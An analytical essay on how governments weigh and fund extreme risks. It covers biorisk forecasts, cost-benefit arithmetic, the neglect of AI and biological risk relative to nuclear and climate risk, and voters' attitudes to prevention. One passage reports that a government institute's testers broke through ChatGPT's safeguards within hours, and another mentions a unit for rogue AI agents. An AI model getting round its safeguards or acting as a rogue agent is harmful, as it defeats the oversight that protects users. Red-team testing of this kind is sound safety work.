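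Forecasts about biology have gone wrong in both directions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The forecasters expected AI to do this around 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists within months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

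Experts had expected that test result to make the risk about five times higher, but later estimates did not rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. The panels and definitions differed a little, but the test result seems to have affected forecasts less once it had happened than when it was hypothetical. The forecasters also disagreed enormously. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and a quarter put it at 1% or higher.

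The same forecasters predicted the result of an experiment. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and let a randomly chosen group use AI models as well as the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, whose median forecast for the AI group was 40%, did worst. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate of that risk fell to 0.2%.

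Forecasters thus underestimated how soon AI's test scores would rise and overestimated how soon it would give novices practical help. Officials cannot correct both errors by raising or lowering every estimate. The trial used models from summer 2025, so its result may not hold for models available in late 2026.

In July 2026 an AI system matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, and the institute now publishes the median forecast of four leading AI models. In September the median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. The 2050 figure is three times the human panel's, but the individual models' estimates for that date ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models are very good at forecasting ordinary questions, but human forecasters' skill on such questions has so far not predicted their views on long-run risk.

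### From a probability to a budget

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more to reduce extreme risks using the cost-benefit analysis they already apply to road safety and pollution. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war.

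1. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. This leaves a 17% chance of at least one.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1 − 0.83^(1/10) per decade, or about 1.85%.
3. A global catastrophe, by their definition, kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. Each person's chance of dying in one during the decade is therefore at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%.
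4. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which brings the figure down to about 1%. This is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

They then estimate the cost of a package of measures for the United States. The package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a national system for detecting new pathogens in water and sewage, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up and report as less than $400 billion. Most of the money is for biology, and only $10 billion is for AI.

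To compare the cost with the benefit, they need the value of a statistical life, the sum that people's willingness to pay for small cuts in their risk of death implies for one death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The benefit of a programme is then:

benefit = number of people × cut in each person's risk of death × value of a statistical life

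Cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of 330 million Americans, at $10 million a life, is worth 330 million × 0.001 × $10 million, or $3.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley use more cautious assumptions. They apply the 0.1-point cut to the chance of a catastrophe that would not kill everyone. They also value a life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and treat the whole benefit as arriving ten years after the spending, discounted at 7% a year.

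| Assumptions, each added to the one above | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Cut needed to justify $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own risk falls by 0.1 points, at $10 million a life | $3.3 trillion | 0.012 points |
| The catastrophe kills 5 in every 9 people | $1.8 trillion | 0.022 points |
| $7 million a life | $1.3 trillion | 0.031 points |
| Benefits come ten years later, discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion | 0.062 points |

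Even in the last row, the benefits are well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, and using the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. None of these figures depends on caring about people who have not been born. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and their share of the $646 billion is about $517 billion. The figures also exclude any benefit to other countries.

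### Does the calculation hold up?

The probabilities are plainly guesses, but they matter mainly as a limit on how much risk the package can remove, because the formula uses the reduction in risk rather than the total. If the risk is 1.85% a decade, the package has to remove only about a thirtieth of it to break even. If the risk is 0.2%, the package has to remove nearly a third, and below 0.06%, even removing all of the risk would not be enough.

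Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 4.2%. At a constant rate, this is about 1.7% a decade, close to Shulman and Thornley's figure. But the institute counts any event that kills at least 10% of humanity. If the typical event killed only 10%, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $117 billion on the cautious assumptions. The package would then have to remove about a fifth of the risk to pay for itself. That may well be possible, but it is much harder than removing a thirtieth.

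Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small changes in risk, often around 1 in 10,000, such as those workers accept in return for extra pay in a slightly more dangerous job. A modest programme that cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would lower each American's risk of death by about 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade, or about 0.55 in 10,000 a year. For a programme of this size, that weakens another objection, that the value shouldn't be applied to a risk as large as a global catastrophe.

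The figure of $10 million a life becomes unreliable if a government applies it to the whole risk. Removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 a person, or $400,000 for a family of four, which few families could pay. The calculation also values five billion deaths in one catastrophe the same as five billion separate accidental deaths. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the true value could be higher, because regulators have recommended valuing deaths from cancer above accidental deaths, and dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic would be worse than dying in a crash.

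The weakest input is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ wherever people are uncertain about the real one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar but offer no measurement showing that the package would meet it. The Delphi experts were far more optimistic about AI. They thought pragmatic measures would lower the risk from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and they left "pragmatic" largely undefined, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

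AI forecasters may eventually help, though estimating the effect of a policy is harder than predicting an event. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in late 2026 experts still thought AI models were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

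One measure can also reduce the benefit of another. Shulman and Thornley give an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects over 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a detection system would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either one alone cuts the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points. Once one is in place, the other cuts it by only 0.25 points, because there is less risk left to remove. If two departments each claim a 0.5-point cut, adding their claims overstates the total reduction by 0.25 points.

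### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Programmes against unrelated catastrophes can affect one another because the same taxpayers pay for them. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that a government should sometimes reject a programme whose benefit exceeds its cost. Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people with less to spend, so giving up more money hurts them more, and the next programme has to meet a higher standard.

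They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as *w*, the largest share of its consumption that society would give up for ever to be rid of the danger. The cost, *τ*, is the share that it would actually have to give up. A third number, *η*, measures how strongly people dislike risk and how much more an extra dollar matters to them when they are poor. For values of *η* above 1, the benefit and cost in terms of welfare are:

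B = (1 − *w*)^(1−*η*) − 1

K = (1 − *τ*)^(1−*η*) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of:

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". In one of their examples, *η* is 2 and there are three catastrophes, here called X, Y and Z. Averting X is worth half of consumption and costs a third, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. Averting either Y or Z is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25. Averting each catastrophe passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

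| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| Y only | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| X only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| X, Y and Z | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 | 1.37 |
| X and Y | 2.6 ÷ 1.88 | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 | 1.41 |

The best policy can be to avert catastrophes Y and Z and accept the danger of X, even when X is the one the government should choose if it could avert only one. An official who dealt with the worst threat first and then worked down the list would miss this policy. The only general way to find the best policy is to compare every possible combination of catastrophes to avert, and there are 128 combinations for seven catastrophes.

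Martin and Pindyck tried their rule on seven threats, using what they called rough numbers. With *η* at 2, a government should act against a major pandemic virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not against earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With *η* at 4, it should add climate catastrophe to the list and drop bioterrorism and storms. In their estimates, a climate catastrophe was much less likely than a bioterrorist attack but did far more damage, so it becomes a higher priority as people become more averse to large losses. The pandemic virus was in the best set of threats to act against for every combination of risk aversion and impatience they plotted. Their later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), allows for deaths more fully and puts society's willingness to pay to avoid major pandemics at 10% or more of yearly consumption.

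For a finance ministry, judging Shulman and Thornley's package on its own is a reasonable approximation, because the package costs about $120 a year for each American and removes only part of the risk. Martin and Pindyck assumed a larger cost, between 1% and 4% of consumption for ever, to avert each threat.

The problem could return if many departments bring such packages. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, a society faces a large number of identical small catastrophes. Averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, so each is worth averting when judged separately. Under the rule, however, the society would avert only 17 of them if *η* is 2, and six if it is 4. A finance ministry can guard against this problem by adding up the proposals before approving any. If the total comes to several per cent of national consumption, the ministry needs to compare combinations of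 proposals.

### Deciding without a defensible probability

Sometimes officials cannot even list what might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with medicine. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like. With the most advanced AI, some harms may be ones nobody has imagined, and officials cannot assign probabilities to those.

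Under one proposal, one team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed. Repeating the proposed exercise should gradually lengthen the list of known dangers, but the probabilities would still be based on judgement. An official may have to decide before anyone is willing to defend those probabilities, and there are several ways to do so.

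In a **break-even analysis**, officials work out how much a programme would have to reduce a risk to be worth the money, rather than estimating how much it would reduce it. The last column of the earlier table shows the required reduction for Shulman and Thornley's package. They also offer a version for pandemics that doesn't require forecasting unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad in a century, or a 1% chance a year. Cutting that chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures in their package cost each year. The measures would therefore pay for themselves if they prevented about one such pandemic in five.

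The objection to break-even analysis is that someone still has to judge whether a programme could reduce the risk by the required amount, and nobody can do this for cheap programmes. On the cautious assumptions, a $10 billion AI research programme would break even if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Supporters of almost any programme could claim that it would do this, even if it had no effect. Break-even analysis is most informative when the required reduction is large enough for people to debate whether it is achievable, as it is for pandemics. It can show that a programme would need an implausibly large reduction in risk to justify its cost, but it is a poor way to choose between cheap programmes.

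**Robustness** means choosing a policy that does reasonably well in many scenarios over one that does best in a single scenario. Suppose a government can buy either influenza vaccines or equipment that filters the air in public buildings. In an influenza pandemic, the vaccines would save 100,000 lives and the filters 60,000. In a coronavirus pandemic, the vaccines would save nobody and the filters would save 60,000. A government that wanted to limit its worst mistake would buy the filters, because they would save at most 40,000 fewer lives than the vaccines, while the vaccines could save 60,000 fewer than the filters. This approach might have kept Britain from planning so heavily for influenza before 2020.

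But the rule leaves out likelihood. If 99 pandemics in 100 were influenza, the vaccines would save 99,000 lives on average and the filters 60,000, yet officials following the rule would still choose the filters. Their choice also depends on which scenarios they include, and adding one far-fetched scenario can reverse it. They can test for this by removing each scenario in turn. If the preferred policy changes when they drop a scenario that few people believe, they need to discuss that scenario's likelihood after all.

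**Precaution** means acting against a possible disaster without waiting for proof that it will happen. The case for it is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, because governments cannot learn from their mistakes after an extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable and would probably require action to reduce it.

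Precaution can create risks of its own. Strict limits on research with dangerous pathogens could delay a vaccine, and strict limits on AI could delay cures. A rule against taking any chance of disaster may then forbid both the research and the limits on it. Precaution also sets no upper limit on spending. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that policies that treat the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject them. A government can more easily defend a precaution it can later undo, such as a temporary halt to one kind of experiment, than a permanent ban on a whole field.

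## Measuring neglect against nuclear and climate risk

To decide where to spend its next million pounds, a government needs to know how neglected each risk is as well as how large, because a large risk may already have plenty of money and people working on it. In 2021, Ord and colleagues considered AI and biological risks neglected compared with nuclear and climate risk. Whether that is still true in late 2026 depends on how one measures neglect.

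### A test for neglect

Neglect is the gap between what a government does about a risk and what its own standards of cost and benefit would justify. Comparing budgets does not measure that gap. Suppose a government values a life at $10 million and spends $100 million a year on one danger and $1 billion on another. An extra $10 million would prevent two expected deaths from the first danger, a benefit worth $20 million, or five from the second, worth $50 million. By its own standard, the government neglects both dangers, and it neglects the second more despite spending ten times as much on it.

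Officials seldom know what another $10 million would achieve, so they compare risks on things they can count. Five measures are useful: public money, specialist staff, binding law, international bodies with powers of inspection, and political attention. A risk can be neglected on one measure but not on another. The table gives recent figures for each measure, though some are several years older than others.

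| Measure | Nuclear | Climate | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | €442.1 million for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of which €171.4 million is for verification (2026) | About $92 billion in public finance from rich countries to developing ones (2022) | Just over $2.1 million for the Biological Weapons Convention (2024); about £1.5 billion a year for UK biosecurity, broadly defined (2023) | £66 million a year for the UK institute (late 2025 or 2026); $10 million for the US centre (fiscal 2026) |
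| Specialist staff | About 2,500 at the IAEA, across all its work (mid-2020s) | No comparable count, because specialists work in many ministries and agencies | Four posts in the Convention's support unit (agreed in 2022) | Over 100 technical staff in the UK (late 2025 or 2026); under a third of the UK institute's total staff in the US (July 2026) |
| Binding law | Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force since 1970) | Paris Agreement (2015), under which countries set their own targets | Biological Weapons Convention, with 189 parties (September 2025) | National and regional laws, such as the EU's AI Act (2024), but no worldwide treaty |
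| International inspection | IAEA inspectors, though none in the field in Iran from February 2026 | Expert review of national reports | No routine inspections; the UN can investigate alleged use | None |
| Political attention | Regular board meetings of the IAEA, including on Iran (June 2026) | A yearly summit of governments | 119 delegations at a meeting that could not agree on its programme of work (December 2025) | Over £415 million for AI security in the UK Budget (October 2026) |

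### Treaties and inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no international organisation to implement it (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The Implementation Support Unit is a small office in Geneva that organises meetings and collects members' annual reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had sent in that year's report.

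In 2022 the treaty's members agreed to increase the unit's staff from three to four. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five of the unit's officers and an intern who worked at the meeting that December. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introduction to the treaty, gives the treaty's 2024 budget as just over $2.1 million.

The closest comparison is with the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about forty times as much money. Its adopted budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and provides for 210 inspections of the chemical industry and other permitted activities (OPCW, 2025). Nuclear verification gets about five times as much as chemical verification, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

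A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto that. The UN Secretary-General can also investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. He has no standing inspectorate for this and relies on the roster of outside experts and laboratories described in UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). This arrangement could help identify an attacker but does not check whether a country is secretly making a weapon.

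Even the strongest inspectorate has gaps. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. In June it also had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid their contributions, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put the unpaid total at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025.

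IAEA inspectors mainly check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. They cannot stop countries that already have nuclear weapons from using them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and inspections under it had stopped six years earlier. The risk of a new country acquiring nuclear weapons therefore looks much better covered than the risk of war between countries that already have them.

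### Traps in comparing budgets

A nuclear budget can include the weapons themselves. The US Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over the ten years to 2034. Supporters of deterrence would say that some of this money prevents war, but the same weapons make a nuclear catastrophe possible. Counting the whole sum as spending on risk reduction would make almost every other danger look neglected by comparison.

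Climate spending has a similar problem, because much of it also buys something else. A subsidy for a wind farm reduces emissions, but it also pays for electricity that people would have needed anyway. A subsidy that keeps gas bills low can increase emissions. The $92 billion in the table comes from a count by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It avoids some of this confusion because it covers only public finance that donors classed as climate-related. But it leaves out what countries spend at home, and it includes help with floods and droughts that fall far short of a global catastrophe.

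Biosecurity budgets mix extreme risks with routine work on health and farming. When the British government launched its biological security strategy in 2023, it put its biosecurity spending at about £1.5 billion a year, more than twenty times the AI Security Institute's budget. But the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) covers drug-resistant infections, foot-and-mouth disease and invasive species as well as biological weapons, and the achievements it lists include gold medals at the Chelsea Flower Show for exhibits about the yellow-legged hornet and the Colorado beetle.

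Some of the routine work does help with extreme risks. A laboratory that identifies animal diseases can help identify an engineered one, so excluding all such spending would also be wrong. The same difficulty arises in the United States, where Congress gave about $1 billion in fiscal 2024 to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority. The authority pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines against pandemics, but also countermeasures against chemical and nuclear attacks. Its budget was a hundred times that of the government's AI testing centre.

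For AI, funding figures can vary greatly with the period they cover. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reports funding of £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives £360 million, or about $480 million, without stating the period. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

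Dividing the larger British figure by the American one gives a ratio of 48 to 1, but this compares a multi-year total with one year's budget. Using £66 million, or about $88 million, gives less than 9 to 1. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one. On all three ratios, the British institute is better funded.

Spending on AI is also a poor guide to spending on AI safety. The main British research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is about £400 million a year, six times the institute's budget. The American government has promised $5 billion to promote the use of AI in science, 500 times CAISI's annual budget, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Some of this research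 may make AI safer, but that is not its main purpose.

Britain's October 2026 Budget shows several of these problems in one package. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) breaks down the £415 million for AI security:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| National centre for finding vulnerabilities in computer systems | £70 million |
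| First phase of a national cyber defence system | £60 million |

The first item could count towards either biology or AI, but adding it to both totals would count £165 million twice. The biosecurity initiative will also get up to £200 million in credits and access to AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be valuable, but it is company support and does not belong in a count of public spending. Neither does the money AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which they can cut or redirect without asking a government. The cyber money will mostly protect against ordinary attacks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the security package partly as a way to give investors confidence and speed up AI adoption.

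Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also includes £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This is much closer to spending on an extreme risk.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

Climate change receives by far the most public money, even if one counts only a tenth of the $92 billion. But its main international body, the UN climate secretariat, has a core budget of only €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027 together, or about €41 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the IAEA's regular budget. The secretariat also has no inspectors who can enter a power station to check a country's emissions.

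Biological risk ranks near the top for the strength of its international law. Most countries have accepted a complete ban on biological weapons, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target. But biological risk ranks well behind nuclear risk on inspections and on the money and staff of its treaty body. The claim that it is neglected therefore still holds for international institutions. The claim is much weaker for national spending in Britain and the United States, but measuring how much weaker would require separating the money for extreme risks from the rest.

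The support unit's budget also understates international spending on the Convention, because some countries pay for extra projects. One Canadian government grant, *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa* (2026), provides C$4.5 million over about three years for legal help, training and outreach. Its annual value is roughly half the treaty's core budget.

Since 2021, neglect has fallen most for AI. Annual funding for Britain's AI institute is about forty times that of the Biological Weapons Convention and close to the budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate. The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with similar institutes. In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* described AI as "no longer a niche issue in technology policy".

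The old claim no longer holds for political attention to AI. Much of that attention goes to jobs and economic growth, but the risk of losing control of AI now has its own line in a national budget. The claim still holds for international law and inspection. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it gives no international inspector the right to enter a developer's offices and examine a model. The claim also holds for money and staff in the United States, where the companies that build many of the most advanced models are based.

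### Would more money buy more safety?

A small budget is evidence of neglect only if a larger one would reduce the risk by enough to justify the cost. There is a reasonable case that a larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention would not. The treaty has been in force since 1975, and biological weapons have not become as widespread as many commentators feared. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, calls this an underlying success and gives the Convention a major part of the credit.

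Half a century without a catastrophic biological attack is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of an attack were 1% every year, there would still be about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of fifty years without one. The record is better evidence that few governments wanted these weapons than that a future attempt would fail.

Money also seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. Members make decisions by consensus, so a single country can block one. At the 2025 meeting, they could not agree on the programme of work or the rules of procedure, and the meeting ended on the first of its three scheduled days. Doubling the support unit's budget would not have changed that. A larger budget might help more countries submit their annual reports, but inspectors would still need the members' permission to enter a laboratory.

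In December 2024 the United States proposed a lean organisation with a budget of about €41 million a year, around half the OPCW's, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024). It would make compulsory "familiarization visits" to biodefence sites and to each country's highest-security laboratories, possibly instead of routine inspections. Other countries welcomed the proposal as a basis for discussion but had many questions about the visits.

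If COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, such a body would break even by cutting the yearly chance of an equally costly pandemic by roughly 1 in 350,000. Cheap programmes pass this test easily, so passing it is only weak evidence that the body would be worth funding. It is less clear whether its visits would find anything. Biological weapons are easier to develop and hide than other weapons of mass destruction, according to the support unit's own paper, so a euro spent on inspection may achieve less in biology than in the nuclear field.

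Members have been negotiating a smaller step, which would create one mechanism to review scientific developments and another to help countries with peaceful biology. By August 2026 they had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of the text of a wider report on strengthening the treaty. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) notes that they had only five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. If the talks succeed, the support unit will have more work, so a shortage of staff will matter more.

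The evidence that money would help is better for AI. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, and they report such problems to the companies to fix. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside several models in 2026 and found that they listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI.

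The difference in funding probably explains part of this, since the British institute has more than three times as many staff. But it also has closer links with the rest of its government, and the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026. The comparison therefore cannot show how many more flaws CAISI would find with another $10 million.

American politicians from both parties think CAISI needs more money. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that more money would help the centre recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. Pay is a problem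 in Britain too, where staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 and some turned down packages worth millions.

Neither institute can make a company delay a model or fix a fault, and hiring more testers would not change that. The British institute says its work with companies gives it privileged access to their development methods, but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train the top models. Whatever access it has depends on the companies' cooperation, and making that cooperation compulsory would require a law rather than a larger budget.

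## Why governments underinvest in prevention

Ministers who neglect a risk may be doing what voters want, or what they wrongly believe voters want. They may also find the danger hard to imagine, or work in institutions that give them little reason to act on it. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If voters oppose prevention, its supporters have to persuade them, but if voters never hear about prevention work, better publicity might be enough. Most of the research on voters is American and concerns floods, storms and outbreaks of disease, which are far more familiar than an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control.

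### Do voters reward prevention?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared votes with federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted payments such as compensation for ruined crops as relief, and projects such as flood defences and hurricane planning as preparedness. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county when more had been spent there in the three years before the election. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties, such as exposure to hurricanes, could not explain the results, and they adjusted for national swings.

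Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person in a US county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Over the two decades studied, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

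Healy and Malhotra then estimated how much damage the preparedness spending had prevented:

1. An extra 1% of preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million.
3. The extra 1% cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in one cycle.
4. Flood defences last for more than one cycle, but they wear out, and people value later savings less. With 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, each cycle's savings are worth the previous cycle's divided by 1.48. The total is $7.37 ÷ 0.48, or about $15.

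The estimate of $15 in avoided damage per dollar spent is imprecise. The statistical margin of error in the first step of the calculation alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, and governments probably do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less. But even $3 per dollar would be a good return, and presidents gained no votes by pursuing it.

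Healy and Malhotra called voters "myopic", but their tests gave little support to the idea that voters simply reward the most recent spending. Voters responded to relief in much the same way whether it came in the last year before an election or over the last three. Preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term earned no more votes than other preparedness projects, so confusion about whom to credit is not the main reason voters fail to reward preparedness. Large projects also earned no more votes than small ones.

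Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore have been responding to personal payments as much as to the difference between relief and preparedness. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness that benefited them personally.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Malhotra argued in Good Authority that the same incentives helped explain why the United States was so poorly prepared. That is plausible, but the study covered dangers that voters knew well. In 95% of its observations, the county had suffered at least one event in the previous three years that caused $50,000 or more in damage.

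### What voters want when someone asks them

The policies voters reward in elections may differ from the ones they want. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief and 20% said the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

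Respondents also considered an imaginary governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending or avoided doing so. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. More prevention spending raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for more relief spending.

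Survey respondents don't have to pay for the measures they support, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 statewide referendums since 1990 in which legislators had asked voters to approve disaster prevention measures. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all statewide referendums that legislators put to voters over a similar period. One more defeat would have brought the rate down to 73%. The results show that people will sometimes pay for prevention, but 11 votes are too few to establish that prevention is unusually popular.

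In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) found more modest support. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median person gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stressed that this was less than half, but Gilens and colleagues thought it showed strong support because the government's actual share was far lower. Bechtel and Mannino calculated that federal authorities had spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so an even split would have been a huge change in policy.

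Voters may favour prevention but rarely know who has paid for it, which would help reconcile the two surveys with the election study. The researchers told survey respondents what the imaginary governor had spent. Real voters may never hear about a reinforced levee, while television crews film relief arriving. Healy and Malhotra used project size as a rough test of visibility, but had no data on news coverage. They found a hint that publicity helps. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and involved local businesses and residents. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% more favourable in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties might explain this.

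Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. Legislators typically think voters care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention work, so voters hear less about it and have less chance to reward it.

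In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. He expects little backlash if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support the project and officials explain why it is needed. Those conditions are easier to meet for a flood wall than for AI safety research, whose results most voters cannot inspect.

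### Could rational voters still discourage prevention?

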